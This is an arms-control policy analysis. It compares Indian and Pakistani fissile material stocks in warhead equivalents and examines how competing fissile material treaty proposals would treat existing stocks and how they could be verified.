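Analysts compare uranium with plutonium by dividing each stock by the amount one warhead needs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) assume 5 to 6 kilograms of plutonium or 15 to 18 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for a simple Pakistani design in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*. For India, the same group assumes about 4 kilograms of plutonium, according to DT Next's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads*. Using a smaller amount for India would raise its warhead count relative to Pakistan's, so the calculation here uses 5 kilograms of plutonium for both countries. For uranium it uses 18 kilograms, the top of the range, which gives Pakistan a lower count.

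A warhead needs more plutonium if the plutonium is reactor-grade. *Fuzzy Math on Indian Nuclear Weapons* (Whitfield 2016) reports that the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed assumed 8 kilograms per warhead. Dividing the 2025 stocks by the amounts needed per warhead gives the following numbers of warheads. The brackets show the range implied by the error in each stock estimate.

| Material | Kilograms per warhead | India | Pakistan |
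|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 5 | 146 (112–180) | 124 (82–166) |
| Weapon-grade uranium | 18 | 0 | 306 (217–394) |
| Total available for weapons now | | 146 (112–180) | 430 (299–560) |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 8 | 1,375 (625–2,125) | 0 |
| Total with reactor-grade plutonium | | 1,521 (737–2,305) | 430 (299–560) |

Pakistan has almost three times as much material now available for weapons as India, and even its low estimate is well above India's high estimate. Counting all of India's reactor-grade plutonium as well would give India three and a half times as much as Pakistan, with India's low estimate above Pakistan's high one. Better measurements within these ranges would not settle which country is ahead, because that depends on how much of the reactor-grade plutonium is counted. India draws level with Pakistan if it can use about 2.3 tonnes of that plutonium in weapons,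 roughly a fifth of the central estimate.

Counting India's submarine uranium does not change the result. If India enriched all 6.1 tonnes from 30 to 90 percent without losing any U-235, it would have about 2 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, enough for 113 warheads. Its total without reactor-grade plutonium would rise to 259 warheads, still below Pakistan's lowest total. India would also have no fresh fuel for its submarines.

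These totals are ceilings. Actual arsenals are smaller because countries keep some material in reserve, have some in production at any time, and rarely build more warheads than their missiles and aircraft can carry. Albright assumed that about 70 percent of Pakistan's material was in weapons. The same share today would give Pakistan about 300 warheads, far more than the 170 that Kristensen and colleagues estimate. Pakistan therefore seems to have a good deal of unused material.

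India appears to have almost no spare weapon-grade plutonium. At 4 kilograms each, 190 warheads would contain 760 kilograms, slightly more than the central estimate of its entire stock. DT Next's account of the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 estimate adds that India has probably kept some plutonium in reserve, which would widen the discrepancy. Either India has more plutonium than the central estimate, or its warheads use less than 4 kilograms each, or it has fewer than 190 of them. In any of these cases, under a cutoff India would run short of weapon-grade plutonium before Pakistan ran short of fissile material, unless India was willing to use its reactor-grade stock.

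### Should the reactor-grade plutonium count?

This argument goes back to at least 2015, when Dawn reported that India had material for more than 2,000 warheads, while the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organisation, put the number at about 100. Whitfield traced the high figure to Ahmed, who had counted 15 tonnes of Indian reactor-grade plutonium. This plutonium accounted for 1,875 of the 2,165 warheads in Ahmed's total, but Ahmed told Whitfield that 10 tonnes of it were still in spent fuel. Leaving out those 10 tonnes cut the total to 844, and leaving out all reactor-grade plutonium cut it to 219.

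Whitfield was right to exclude plutonium that India had not separated, but that objection no longer helps India against the IPFM figure of 11 tonnes, which covers only separated plutonium.

Reactor-grade plutonium gives off extra heat and radiation. It can also explode too early, as the Indian physicist R. Rajaraman notes, because it contains Pu-240, an isotope that fissions spontaneously and gives off neutrons. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives around the core have finished compressing it. The core then blows itself apart with a much smaller yield than intended, which engineers call a fizzle. This is a good reason to prefer weapon-grade plutonium, but reactor-grade plutonium can still be used in a weapon.

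Most of the case against counting the reserve is about what India would want to do. Whitfield argued in 2016 that Indian leaders treat nuclear weapons largely as political symbols, care more about being able to retaliate than about numbers, and value India's reputation as a responsible nuclear power. Whitfield also argued that they had no need for inferior warheads when they could make 100 or more good ones. This last point is weaker now, because the estimated arsenal has grown from 110 to 120 warheads then to 190, and India may have little weapon-grade plutonium to spare. A government that wanted many more warheads quickly would have more reason to consider using the reserve than it did in 2016.

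India says the plutonium is fuel, and it has begun to use some of it. Its Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in April 2026. IPFM thinks that about 2 tonnes may have gone into fuel for a smaller test reactor and the Kalpakkam reactor's first core. The stock estimates cover only plutonium that has not been in a working reactor, so later editions should subtract most of those 2 tonnes. India intends the Kalpakkam reactor to be the forerunner of six similar ones, according to Physics World's *India's first fast-breeder nuclear reactor achieves criticality* (2026). If each needed nearly 2 tonnes for its first core, the six would use roughly all the remaining plutonium.

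But India started building the first breeder in 2004 and planned to have it running in 2010. If the next six take as long, most of the plutonium will sit in storage for decades as a fuel reserve, and a future government could put it to other uses. India has kept that choice open legally by leaving the plutonium out of its 2009 safeguards agreement with the IAEA and deciding not to open any of its reprocessing plants to the agency's inspectors. The label "not directly available for weapons" in the IPFM tables reflects India's plans for the material, and India has made no binding promise to follow them.

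So the Pakistani count of 2,000 warheads is too high. But counting the reserve as zero is also hard to defend, because India could use it for weapons, though with some delay, technical risk and diplomatic damage. Pakistan can fairly cite the reserve as a source of worry, but not as an existing arsenal.

### When a freeze hurts the side that is behind

Let *G* be India's stock minus Pakistan's on the day a cutoff takes effect. Let *a* be the amount India would otherwise add each year and *b* the amount Pakistan would add. If both rates stay constant and there is no treaty, the gap after *t* years is

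*G* + (*a* − *b*)*t*.

If there is a treaty and both sides obey it, the gap stays at *G*. The gap with a treaty differs from the gap without one by (*a* − *b*)*t*, which does not depend on *G*. A cutoff therefore leaves Pakistan further behind than it would have been only if Pakistan is producing faster than India. If India is producing faster, the cutoff helps Pakistan, and more so the longer it lasts.

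Pakistani diplomats talk mostly about *G*, but their argument that signing would leave Pakistan further behind depends only on *a* and *b*. The size of the existing gap might still make Pakistan unsafe with or without a treaty, or give it grounds to ask for something in return for signing.

Suppose one country has 100 units and the other has 10. If each adds 5 a year, the gap stays at 90 with or without a cutoff. If the smaller country adds 10 a year and the larger adds 5, the gap closes in 18 years, but a cutoff on the first day would keep it at 90. If the larger adds 10 a year and the smaller adds 5, the gap grows to 180 after 18 years without a cutoff, twice what it would have been with one.

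### Khushab against Dhruva

The best evidence for Pakistan's objection is the two countries' production of weapon-grade plutonium. India makes it mainly in one reactor, Dhruva, near Mumbai, having shut down the smaller CIRUS reactor in 2010. Pakistan has four reactors at Khushab. Kristensen and colleagues note that the fourth may be nearly twice as powerful as each of the others, and that Pakistan completed three of the four within the past 15 years.

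At the end of 2014, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that India had about 550 kilograms and Pakistan about 205. IPFM's figures for the beginning of 2025 are 730 and 620. If the two groups' estimates are comparable, India added about 18 kilograms a year over the decade and Pakistan about 41, and the gap shrank from 345 kilograms to 110. India's rate is at the top of the range of 12 to 18 kilograms a year that an unsigned website, *Nuclear Arsenal of India*, gives for Dhruva's output. Pakistan's rate is close to the 44 kilograms a year that Crail's 2011 figures implied for four reactors of the original size.

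At those rates Pakistan would catch up with India in about five years, around the end of 2029. IPFM's figures for 2024 and 2025 suggest that India added 30 kilograms and Pakistan 40, a pace at which catching up would take 11 years. Those one-year differences are less reliable, since rounding alone could account for much of them. Both rates for Pakistan assume that it is reprocessing the fuel from all four reactors, which outsiders cannot confirm.

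On this measure Pakistan's objection is correct. A cutoff today would stop Pakistan from catching up, and a cutoff at the end of 2014 would have left it with a third of the weapon-grade plutonium it has now.

Counting other material changes the result. Pakistan has also been adding roughly 200 to 240 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for about 20 warheads at the amounts per warhead used above. Kristensen and colleagues put the figure at 14 to 27. India produces enough weapon-grade plutonium for about 4 to 6 warheads a year. If only this material counts, Pakistan has a growing lead, which a cutoff would freeze.

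India's reactor-grade output could be much larger than either. Three of its reprocessing plants handle spent fuel from power reactors, and each is designed to process 100 tonnes a year. The fuel is about 0.4 percent plutonium, so the three plants could separate 1.2 tonnes a year, enough for 150 warheads at 8 kilograms each. Reprocessing plants often run far below their design capacity, and India's have a poor record. But India would need to separate only about 120 kilograms a year, a tenth of that maximum, for its total to grow faster than Pakistan's.

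| What counts | Gap at the start of 2025 | Change without a treaty | Effect of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | India ahead by 110 kg | Shrinks by 10 to 23 kg a year | Stops Pakistan from catching up |
| All material available for weapons | Pakistan ahead by about 280 warheads' worth | Grows by about 15 warheads' worth a year | Stops Pakistan's lead from growing |
| The same, plus India's reactor-grade plutonium | India ahead by about 1,090 warheads' worth | Grows if India separates more than about 120 kg of reactor-grade plutonium a year | Probably stops India's lead from growing |

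The last row applies only if a treaty would stop India from adding to the unsafeguarded reserve. India could still separate plutonium for its breeders, but it would have to convince inspectors that the new plutonium was going into fuel. A treaty without such inspections would benefit Pakistan much less.

The past decade shows how much these measures differ. At the end of 2014, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that India had 2.9 tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium, and Ahmed's figure from about the same time was 5 tonnes. IPFM's latest estimate is 11 tonnes. Even allowing for different methods, India may have added 6 to 8 tonnes, enough for 750 to 1,000 warheads at 8 kilograms each. Over the same period, Pakistan added enough plutonium and uranium for about 220 warheads. If Pakistan is right to count the reserve, the gap widened while Pakistan was blocking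 the treaty that could have limited the reserve's growth.

Pakistan is far behind but catching up under one combination of assumptions, in which India's existing reserve counts and India adds nothing more to it. India's lead would then be about 1,090 warheads' worth, and Pakistan would narrow it by about 15 a year, so closing it would take more than 70 years.

### The breeder

India's new breeder reactor could soon sharply increase the country's production of weapon-grade plutonium. The reactor's core sits inside a blanket of uranium, and neutrons that escape from the core turn U-238 in the blanket into plutonium that is mostly Pu-239. The reactor can therefore burn reactor-grade plutonium in its core while producing weapon-grade plutonium in the blanket. It could produce 100 to 150 kilograms a year, according to the website that gives Dhruva's output. The website is a weak source for such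 an important number, but even half as much would be several times Dhruva's production.

India could not use this plutonium until it had reprocessed the blanket. The plant it is building at Kalpakkam to reprocess the breeder's spent fuel was originally due in 2014. A parliamentary committee now expects the plant to be commissioned in December 2029, according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

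If everything ran on schedule, the plant would open at about the time Pakistan caught up with India in weapon-grade plutonium. India's potential output would then rise from about 18 kilograms a year to between 118 and 168, compared with Pakistan's 41. The gap would reopen and grow by 77 to 127 kilograms a year, and within two years it could be wider than it is now.

The history of India's breeder programme gives little reason to expect it to run on schedule. The reactor was more than 15 years late and cost over twice its original budget. That record supports Krepon's dismissal of the Pakistani worst case. India may also want all of the new plutonium to fuel more breeders, which is the official purpose of the breeders.

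A Pakistani planner who takes India's breeder reactor seriously still has a strong reason to want a cutoff before 2030. Separating plutonium from the breeder's blanket for weapons would count as new production, so the treaty would forbid it. India would keep its reserve of reactor-grade plutonium but could no longer legally use it to produce weapon-grade plutonium for weapons.

### Does imported uranium help India's weapons programme?

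The claim that the 2008 waiver helps India build weapons is based on India's shortage of uranium. Before the waiver, India's power reactors and weapons programme had to share its small domestic supply. In a 2006 text published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the former American non-proliferation official Robert Einhorn wrote that the deal would let India buy "desperately needed uranium" abroad while leaving it free to expand production for weapons. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, raised the concern that India's plan to separate its civilian and military plants might allow a rapid expansion. Jaffer (2019), in *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal*, argued from Islamabad that India's military programme was already benefiting.

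The mechanism is plausible because imports can fuel the reactors that India has put under safeguards, which leaves domestic uranium for the rest. Extra uranium would be especially useful if India ran an unsafeguarded power reactor to make weapon-grade plutonium. Operators would have to remove the fuel early, before too much Pu-239 turned into Pu-240, so the reactor would use fuel much faster than when run for electricity.

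The estimates show little sign of this so far. India's weapon-grade plutonium grew by about 18 kilograms a year in the decade after 2014, no more than Dhruva could make alone. Uranium was evidently not the only constraint, because India also needs reactors to use it in. That may change because, according to IPFM, India plans another reactor of Dhruva's size at Vizag, on the east coast, and is expanding its enrichment plant at Rattehalli.

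In the formula, the waiver can only raise *a*, which makes a cutoff more useful to Pakistan. If the waiver has made no difference, *a* stays low and Pakistan's lock-in argument is stronger, but its complaint about Indian bombs loses its force. Pakistan can make both arguments only if India has already turned the imports into a large stock, and the unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium is the only material in the estimates that could be such a stock. Imported fuel in safeguarded reactors would not have produced this plutonium directly, but it could have freed more Indian uranium for the reactors that did.

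### What could still go wrong for Pakistan

Pakistan has a good reply to this. A cutoff would freeze the amount of fissile material, but India could later turn its reserve into warheads. If it did, Pakistan would have no lawful way to respond in kind, because its Khushab reactors would be shut down or under inspection.

The treaty does not create this danger, since India can convert the reserve without one. Pakistan would give up the ability to respond with new production, but that ability is limited. At about 20 warheads' worth a year, Pakistan would need almost 70 years to match the central estimate of India's reserve. It could respond faster with its unused material, which a plain cutoff would let it keep. At current estimates, Pakistan could build well over 100 more warheads after a ban, even after holding back the 30 percent that Albright allowed for reserves and material in process.

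Cheating is a separate risk. If India secretly produced an amount *c* each year while Pakistan complied, the gap under the treaty would be *G* + *ct*. That is worse for Pakistan than no treaty if *c* exceeds *a* − *b*. So Pakistan could tolerate some cheating if India would otherwise outproduce it by a wide margin, but none if Pakistan would otherwise produce faster.

The exemption for submarine fuel would make it easier for India to cheat, because navies resist inspections of their fuel. India does need such fuel. *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites Indian media reports that the country commissioned a third nuclear-powered missile submarine in April 2026. The estimates imply that India's stock of uranium enriched to 30 percent grew by about 0.4 tonnes during 2024. Enriching that increase to 90 percent would yield about 130 kilograms,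 enough for seven warheads. Pakistan has no nuclear-powered submarines and would gain nothing from the exemption.

Seven warheads' worth a year would be a serious violation and more than India's current output of weapon-grade plutonium, but it is small compared with what India could openly add from its reprocessing plants without a treaty. Those plants would also need close monitoring under a treaty. If they separated 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors missed 1 percent, 12 kilograms would go unaccounted for annually.

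### Gap, ratio and having enough

The formula measures disadvantage as an absolute gap, which favours supporters of a cutoff. Measuring it as a ratio gives a different answer. If the countries again start with 100 units and 10, and each adds 5 a year, after 18 years they have 190 and 100. The gap is still 90, but the ratio is now less than two to one, whereas a cutoff would have kept it at ten to one. By this measure, a freeze hurts the smaller side whenever its stock is growing by a larger percentage than its rival's, even if it adds fewer units each year.

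If India's reserve is counted, India leads by three and a half to one. Pakistan's material is growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, so India would have to add about 70 warheads' worth annually to keep that ratio. This would require about half a tonne of reactor-grade plutonium a year on top of Dhruva's output. If India is separating less than that but more than about 120 kilograms, the absolute gap is growing while the ratio shrinks, and each government can support its case with an honest calculation.

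Neither measure is much help in judging whether Pakistan can deter India. Deterrence requires that enough Pakistani warheads survive an attack to do damage India would find unacceptable. If India destroyed nine in ten of Pakistan's 170 warheads, 17 would be left. Extra Indian warheads would reduce that number only if India could find and hit the mobile launchers and storage sites, which depends more on intelligence and accurate missiles than on plutonium. India could also attack some of these targets with conventional weapons. In May 2025 its conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda associate with nuclear missions. Missile defences could also raise the number of warheads Pakistan needs, and Pakistan is developing a multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, to counter them.

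Kristensen and Korda note that in the past decade India has put more emphasis on longer-range weapons that appear to be aimed at China. India would judge its needs under a cutoff partly against China's stock, so it might not see even a large lead over Pakistan as a surplus.

If Pakistan needs only enough warheads for deterrence, it could accept a ban. Kristensen and colleagues think its arsenal could reach about 200 warheads by the late 2020s and might then level off, unless India expands significantly. Pakistan already has enough fissile material for that many warheads, with plenty left over. They estimate that it has been adding only 5 to 10 warheads a year, about a third of what its annual production of material would allow.

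Under a cutoff, Pakistan could run short of plutonium sooner. Its policy of "full spectrum deterrence" calls for weapons of every size and range, including short-range missiles to stop an Indian armoured advance. These missiles need compact plutonium warheads, which Pakistan was already moving towards, according to Crail. Pakistan has enough plutonium for about 124 warheads at 5 kilograms each if it sets none aside, and boosted designs might allow more. How many more Pakistan wants will depend partly on the Indian army, whatever happens to India's fissile stocks.

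## Ways to bring existing stocks into a fissile material treaty

Pakistan's *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* is the most detailed account of the treaty the country would accept instead of a plain cutoff. Pakistan submitted it to the Conference on Disarmament in August 2015 as a working paper for discussion, and reserved the right to take a different position in negotiations. The paper sorts fissile material by use and proposes a rule for each category.

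| Category | Existing material | New production |
|---|---|---|
| In deployed warheads, or in warhead components in storage | Left alone until talks on a nuclear weapons convention | Banned |
| Set aside for weapons or as a strategic reserve, plus anything from an unsafeguarded plant that its owner has not designated for civilian or permitted military use | "Mutual and balanced reductions", regional or global | Banned |
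| From retired warheads and those awaiting dismantlement | Under verification, never to return to weapons | Banned |
| Declared excess to weapon needs | Under verification | Banned |
| For permitted military uses, such as submarine fuel | Under verification | Allowed under verification |
| For civilian use | Under verification | Allowed under verification |

Some of these rules would have immediate effects. France would have to give up its plan to make new warheads from material it took out of old ones. The United States would have to admit inspectors to most of its 49.4 tonnes of plutonium that is not directly available for weapons. According to IPFM, much of this plutonium is still in the form of weapon components. India would have to let inspectors check its submarine fuel. Pakistan also wants every nuclear-armed state to account for material missing from its records.

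For unused weapons material, the 2015 paper proposes only reductions, which would let each country keep a reserve of whatever size the parties agreed on. This is softer than what Akram had offered in June 2014, when Pakistan's first choice was full safeguards. The International Panel on Fissile Materials pointed out that full safeguards would leave governments no working stock and so freeze their arsenals.

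Pakistan would also keep a veto inside the treaty. An executive council with permanent seats for the "major stakeholders" would take every decision by consensus. The treaty would run for a limited period and could be renewed only by consensus, so a single objection could end it. That is hard to reconcile with Pakistan's demand that material from retired warheads never return to weapons, because the ban on returning it would expire with the treaty.

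### How the definitions reach India's plutonium

The paper never mentions India's power-reactor plutonium by name, the stock that matters most to Pakistan's case, but two of its definitions cover that plutonium.

One way to bring in existing stocks is through the definition of fissile material. Pakistan wants the definition to include anything usable in a nuclear weapon, such as reactor-grade plutonium, and prefers the term "special fissionable material" from the IAEA's statute. Podvig (2016) explains in *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty* that this term includes all enriched uranium, even ordinary power-station fuel, and would extend verification to virtually every stage of the nuclear industry. It would also include plutonium still in spent fuel, so the plutonium in India's unsafeguarded spent fuel could count as well as the roughly 11 tonnes India has already separated.

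A narrow definition of fissile material could leave out the stock that worries Pakistan, even if the treaty covered existing stocks. A few members of the 25-state expert group that met in 2014 and 2015 wanted to count only weapon-grade material, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015). India's reactor-grade plutonium would then fall outside the treaty, and India could keep adding to it without inspections.

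The other definition covers unused weapons material, which includes anything from an unsafeguarded plant unless its owner has designated it for civilian or permitted military use. India would have to either formally designate the plutonium as civilian, which would let it keep every kilogram for its reactors under inspection, or accept that the plutonium would be subject to reductions. Because the civilian designation would take away India's privacy but not otherwise interfere with its official plans for the material, this part of Pakistan's proposal is hard to dismiss as a trick.

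The phrase "mutual and balanced" leaves more room for argument. At the amounts per warhead used earlier, Pakistan has enough material for about 260 warheads beyond its estimated 170. India has enough for about 1,375 in its reactor-grade reserve and almost no spare weapon-grade plutonium. If each country gave up enough material for 260 warheads, Pakistan's reserve would be gone and India would still have enough for more than 1,100. If each gave up half its reserve, India's advantage would fall from about 1,115 warheads' worth to about 560. Only removing both reserves, or setting a common ceiling on them, would make them equal. Pakistan's paper calls for reductions that address "the existing asymmetries", which rules out equal cuts and probably means a common ceiling.

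Warheads would stay out of the calculation. The International Panel on Fissile Materials noted in 2014 that outside estimates put Pakistan's arsenal at 100 to 120 warheads and India's at 90 to 110, so removing all other stocks would give Pakistan the parity it sought. The latest estimates, 170 warheads for Pakistan and 190 for India, lead to much the same result.

The exemption for components in storage would help Pakistan more than India. Pakistan could protect its surplus by shaping it into warhead parts before the treaty took effect, and the panel suspected Pakistan might intend to hold its whole stockpile in that form. India could protect its reserve this way only by making weapon parts from reactor-grade plutonium, which it has good technical reasons to avoid.

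### Whether Pakistan's treaty would disarm anyone

Pakistan argues that a cutoff does nothing for disarmament. This criticism applies in part to Pakistan's own proposed treaty, which, like the 2014 version, would leave existing warheads to a later convention.

The proposal would still do more than a cutoff in countries with a large surplus. If a Russian warhead contains about 4 kilograms of plutonium, as analysts assume an Indian one does, about 70 of Russia's 88 tonnes of military plutonium are outside its warheads. A cutoff would leave all 70 tonnes available for new weapons, while reductions could remove much of it and make any later cut in warheads harder to reverse. The treaty Pakistan proposes would therefore partly address its objection to a cutoff, though mostly by limiting future arsenals.

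It would also create a bad incentive in the years before it took effect. Switzerland warned in 2013 that a cutoff limited to future production might encourage governments to make as much material as possible before ratifying, or to delay the treaty while they did so. Pakistan's exemption for weapons would also encourage them to put that material into warheads quickly, as Krepon noted of the 2014 version. Negotiators could weaken the incentive by exempting only warheads built before an earlier date, but inspectors would then have to work out when each country had built its warheads.

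### Rival proposals

The United States' *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) is the simplest version of a cutoff. It would ban parties from producing fissile material for weapons after the treaty took effect, and from using any material produced after that date in weapons. It would not restrict how they used older material. France (2015) offered another draft production ban after the expert group finished its work.

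Several governments would add voluntary measures to a cutoff, according to the United Nations' *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2013), which collects the views of 37 states. Australia wanted a mechanism through which countries could choose to commit excess military stocks irreversibly to peaceful use. Canada was open to more transparency about stocks, and to the inspection and disposal of excess material, in the treaty or alongside it. These steps would be easy to agree on because they would be optional. The United Nations reports that some members of the later expert group feared the measures might backfire, because a government could stop declaring material excess if it expected permanent obligations to follow. The value of a voluntary scheme to Pakistan would depend on how much India chose to do under it.

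A stronger option is a one-way rule, under which material that leaves the weapons programme can never go back. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009) is built around such a rule. Canada, Japan and the Netherlands' *Letter dated 2009/09/16 from the Permanent Representatives* (2009) put the draft before the Conference. Each party would declare all its civilian material, material it had called excess and fuel for military reactors, and promise never to use any of it in weapons. Whenever a party reduced its arsenal, the material from retired warheads would become excess too. Parties would not have to declare or reduce the material they kept for weapons.

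The draft's effect on India would depend on who decided which material was civilian. In its explanatory notes, the panel recommends treating all plutonium with less than 90 percent Pu-239 as civilian because, as far as it knew, nobody had separated such plutonium primarily for weapons. India's reserve would then go under safeguards. But the panel also invites each country, before it joins, to set apart any older material it wants to keep available for weapons, and the articles themselves contain no 90 percent limit. India could therefore keep its reserve available for weapons. If negotiators made the limit binding, the draft would meet much of Pakistan's security concern without affecting warheads or weapon-grade stocks.

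The most ambitious alternative would split the treaty into parts. Mian (2000) proposed a framework convention under which members would commit to eliminating nuclear weapons and weapon-usable material, set up a register of stocks, and negotiate targets for reducing them in stages. In June 2010 Brazil's foreign minister told the Conference that a treaty had to address existing stocks (UN Geneva, 2010), and Brazil submitted a proposal for an umbrella treaty with two protocols.

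In *Proposal for a Framework Agreement Structure of a Treaty on Fissile Material*, Câmara and Mian (2018) propose an umbrella treaty under which governments would report their stocks every year. Its first protocol would ban production for weapons and put civilian and excess material under safeguards. Câmara and Mian estimate that these safeguards would cover about half the world's fissile material, measured by the number of weapons it could make. Under the second protocol, which covers older weapons material, governments would declare what they had recovered from dismantled warheads or expected to recover from warheads awaiting dismantlement. They would put this material under safeguards, keeping back only enough to sustain their remaining arsenals.

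Marcelo Câmara, a Brazilian diplomat, argued that an umbrella treaty with separate protocols on production and stocks would reassure governments from the start that stocks had a place in the process. The protocol on stocks might still never take effect. The model is the United Nations climate convention, which had 197 parties in February 2018 when its Kyoto Protocol had 192, so countries could evidently join the convention without joining the protocol. India could accept the umbrella treaty and the ban on production and then refuse the protocol on stocks, which would leave Pakistan with the cutoff it had always opposed. Pakistan might ask for both protocols to take effect together, but then any country with large stocks could prevent a cutoff by rejecting the protocol on stocks.

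Brazil also tried to change the mandate. In July 2010 its ambassador, as president of the Conference, proposed a working group to negotiate a production ban "while taking into consideration all other matters related to fissile material". Like Shannon's compromise, this wording would have allowed members to discuss stocks but guaranteed nothing about them. Pakistan was among the members that did not explicitly support the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *A new draft programme of work but the same challenges remain*.

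A second UN group of 25 states, which again did not include Pakistan, reported in 2018 and still mentioned an umbrella treaty with later protocols as one of many possibilities. Meyer (2018), in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, complained that the group had produced a "menu" of options much like its predecessor's without narrowing the choice. The group's members met behind closed doors and had no incentive to give up their preferred positions.

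The table shows what would happen to the disputed stocks under each proposal. None of the five would remove material from warheads in service.

| Proposal | Military reserves outside warheads | Material from warheads retired later | India's reactor-grade plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2006 | Owner keeps them | Owner may reuse it | India keeps it |
| Cutoff with voluntary declarations | Owner keeps what it does not volunteer | Owner may reuse what it does not volunteer | India decides |
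| International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2009 | Owner keeps them | Barred from weapons | Barred from weapons if classed as civilian |
| Two protocols, as described by Câmara and Mian | Owner keeps enough for its current arsenal | Barred from weapons | Barred from weapons if classed as civilian |
| Pakistan, 2015 | Negotiated reductions | Barred from weapons | Negotiated reductions, or barred from weapons if classed as civilian |

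### Why India and the large powers refuse

In the United Nations collection, India replied that the treaty "must be" one for banning future production. It gave no separate reason for leaving out stocks, but two of its other conditions conflict directly with Pakistan's plan. India wanted a global treaty without "any regional specificity", whereas Pakistan would allow regional reductions. India also wanted no undue burden on permitted military activities, which would include making fuel for its submarines. It came close to conceding Pakistan's point on disarmament when it described the treaty as a step towards disarmament and "not in itself" a disarmament measure.

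China probably explains part of India's resistance to a regional deal. At the amounts per warhead used earlier, China's military stocks are enough for about 1,360 warheads, roughly nine times as many as India could make from its weapon-grade plutonium. Only India's reactor-grade reserve closes that gap, and cutting it to match Pakistan would leave India far behind China in material. India did not make this argument in its reply, but Pakistan makes the same argument about its asymmetry with India. Including China in the reductions would help India, but China would then presumably ask about the United States and Russia.

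China also told the UN, without giving a reason, that the treaty should cover only future production. Britain left open whether existing stocks should be included "in some way". Russia was not among the 37 governments in the collection.

France argued that a treaty about shutting down production excludes existing stocks "by definition". This assumes the point in dispute, because governments disagree about the treaty's scope. France also described the goal as a quantitative limit on arsenals, but a cutoff would not limit France's own arsenal if the country can build new warheads from the material in old ones.

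The United States gave two practical reasons for leaving stocks out. Including them would make the treaty much harder to negotiate, and countries were already eliminating material by other means, which a link to the treaty might slow down. The first reason still holds, because most of the governments whose stocks would be covered oppose including them. The second is weaker now, because commitments made outside such a treaty have proved easy to drop. Russia has left the plutonium disposition agreement, and in May 2025 the United States ended its own programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry, according to IPFM.

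Some members of the expert group revived the argument that the mandate ruled out past production, and concluded that the group did not even need to review the different kinds of existing material. Shannon's report had left open whether the mandate ruled out past production.

Governments without nuclear weapons, including some outside the developing world, were more willing to include stocks, and they would bear little of the burden of doing so. Norway thought a treaty would reach its full potential only with measures on existing material. Hungary suggested phasing out stockpiles, with a later protocol to account for them, so that the dispute would not delay verification of the cutoff.

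### Why past production is hard to check

Inspectors checking a production ban can measure what enters and leaves a plant from the day the treaty begins, but to check existing stocks they have to reconstruct decades of activity they did not see. They would estimate how much a country had ever produced, then subtract what it had used in nuclear tests and reactors, lost in waste or sent abroad. An error that is small relative to total production can be large relative to the remaining stock. If a country made 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors could estimate this only to within 5 percent, they could miss 50 kilograms, enough for ten warheads.

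Some experts told the UN group that their countries might be unable to give a fully accurate account of fissile material production over such a long period, according to the United Nations. Many of the plants are old and were not designed for monitoring.

Warheads raise a different problem because the shape, mass and composition of their parts can reveal secret designs. Nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also legally bound not to help other countries acquire weapons. Some experts argued that inspectors could not tell material inside weapons from other material in classified form without learning too much. Câmara and Mian propose "managed access", in which inspectors see enough to confirm that dismantled material has not gone missing while the host hides sensitive details. Ordinary safeguards would begin once the owner had converted the material into an unclassified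 form. This plan is workable for material leaving an arsenal, but it would not reveal how much remained inside.

The remaining difficulty is that inspectors have no independent baseline for checking a government's declared total, because outside estimates are too rough. The next table uses the estimates for the start of 2025 and the same amounts per warhead as before.

| Stock | Estimate (tonnes) | Width of the range (tonnes) | Width in warheads' worth |
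|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, HEU | 672 ± 120 | 240 | about 13,300 |
| Russia, military plutonium | 88 ± 8 | 16 | 3,200 |
| India, reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | 11 ± 6 | 12 | 1,500 |
| India, weapon-grade plutonium | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.34 | 68 |
| Pakistan, HEU | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 3.2 | about 180 |
| Pakistan, plutonium | 0.62 ± 0.21 | 0.42 | 84 |

The uncertainty about Russia's HEU alone amounts to enough material for more warheads than exist in the world. The uncertainty about Pakistan's stocks is smaller but proportionally just as troublesome. If the central estimates were right, Pakistan could declare the lowest figure in each range and hide about 130 warheads' worth of material, equivalent to roughly three quarters of its estimated arsenal, without contradicting any outside estimate.

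Inspectors with access to plants and records could do better than outside analysts. Pakistan insists in its paper that no "insurmountable technical barrier" prevents inspection of the whole fuel cycle, and many members of the expert group believed that suitable techniques could be developed. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then gave them all up, told the UN that political will could overcome the technical difficulties. Its own case was easier, though, because a country with no remaining arsenal has much less to keep secret.

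Even an unverified declaration might have some value. Supporters in the expert group thought that declarations would build confidence and give later disarmament a starting point. Opponents feared that figures nobody could confirm would lead to false accusations of cheating. That concern is serious for India and Pakistan, because each would examine the other's figures for signs of a hidden reserve.

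Inspectors could verify a one-way rule without a baseline figure for a country's total stock, because they would only have to track material after its owner handed it over. Pakistan's balanced reductions would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to establish how much each side had left. Pakistan also wants to exempt material in weapons, which would add to the difficulty, since either government could claim that any missing material was in its warheads.

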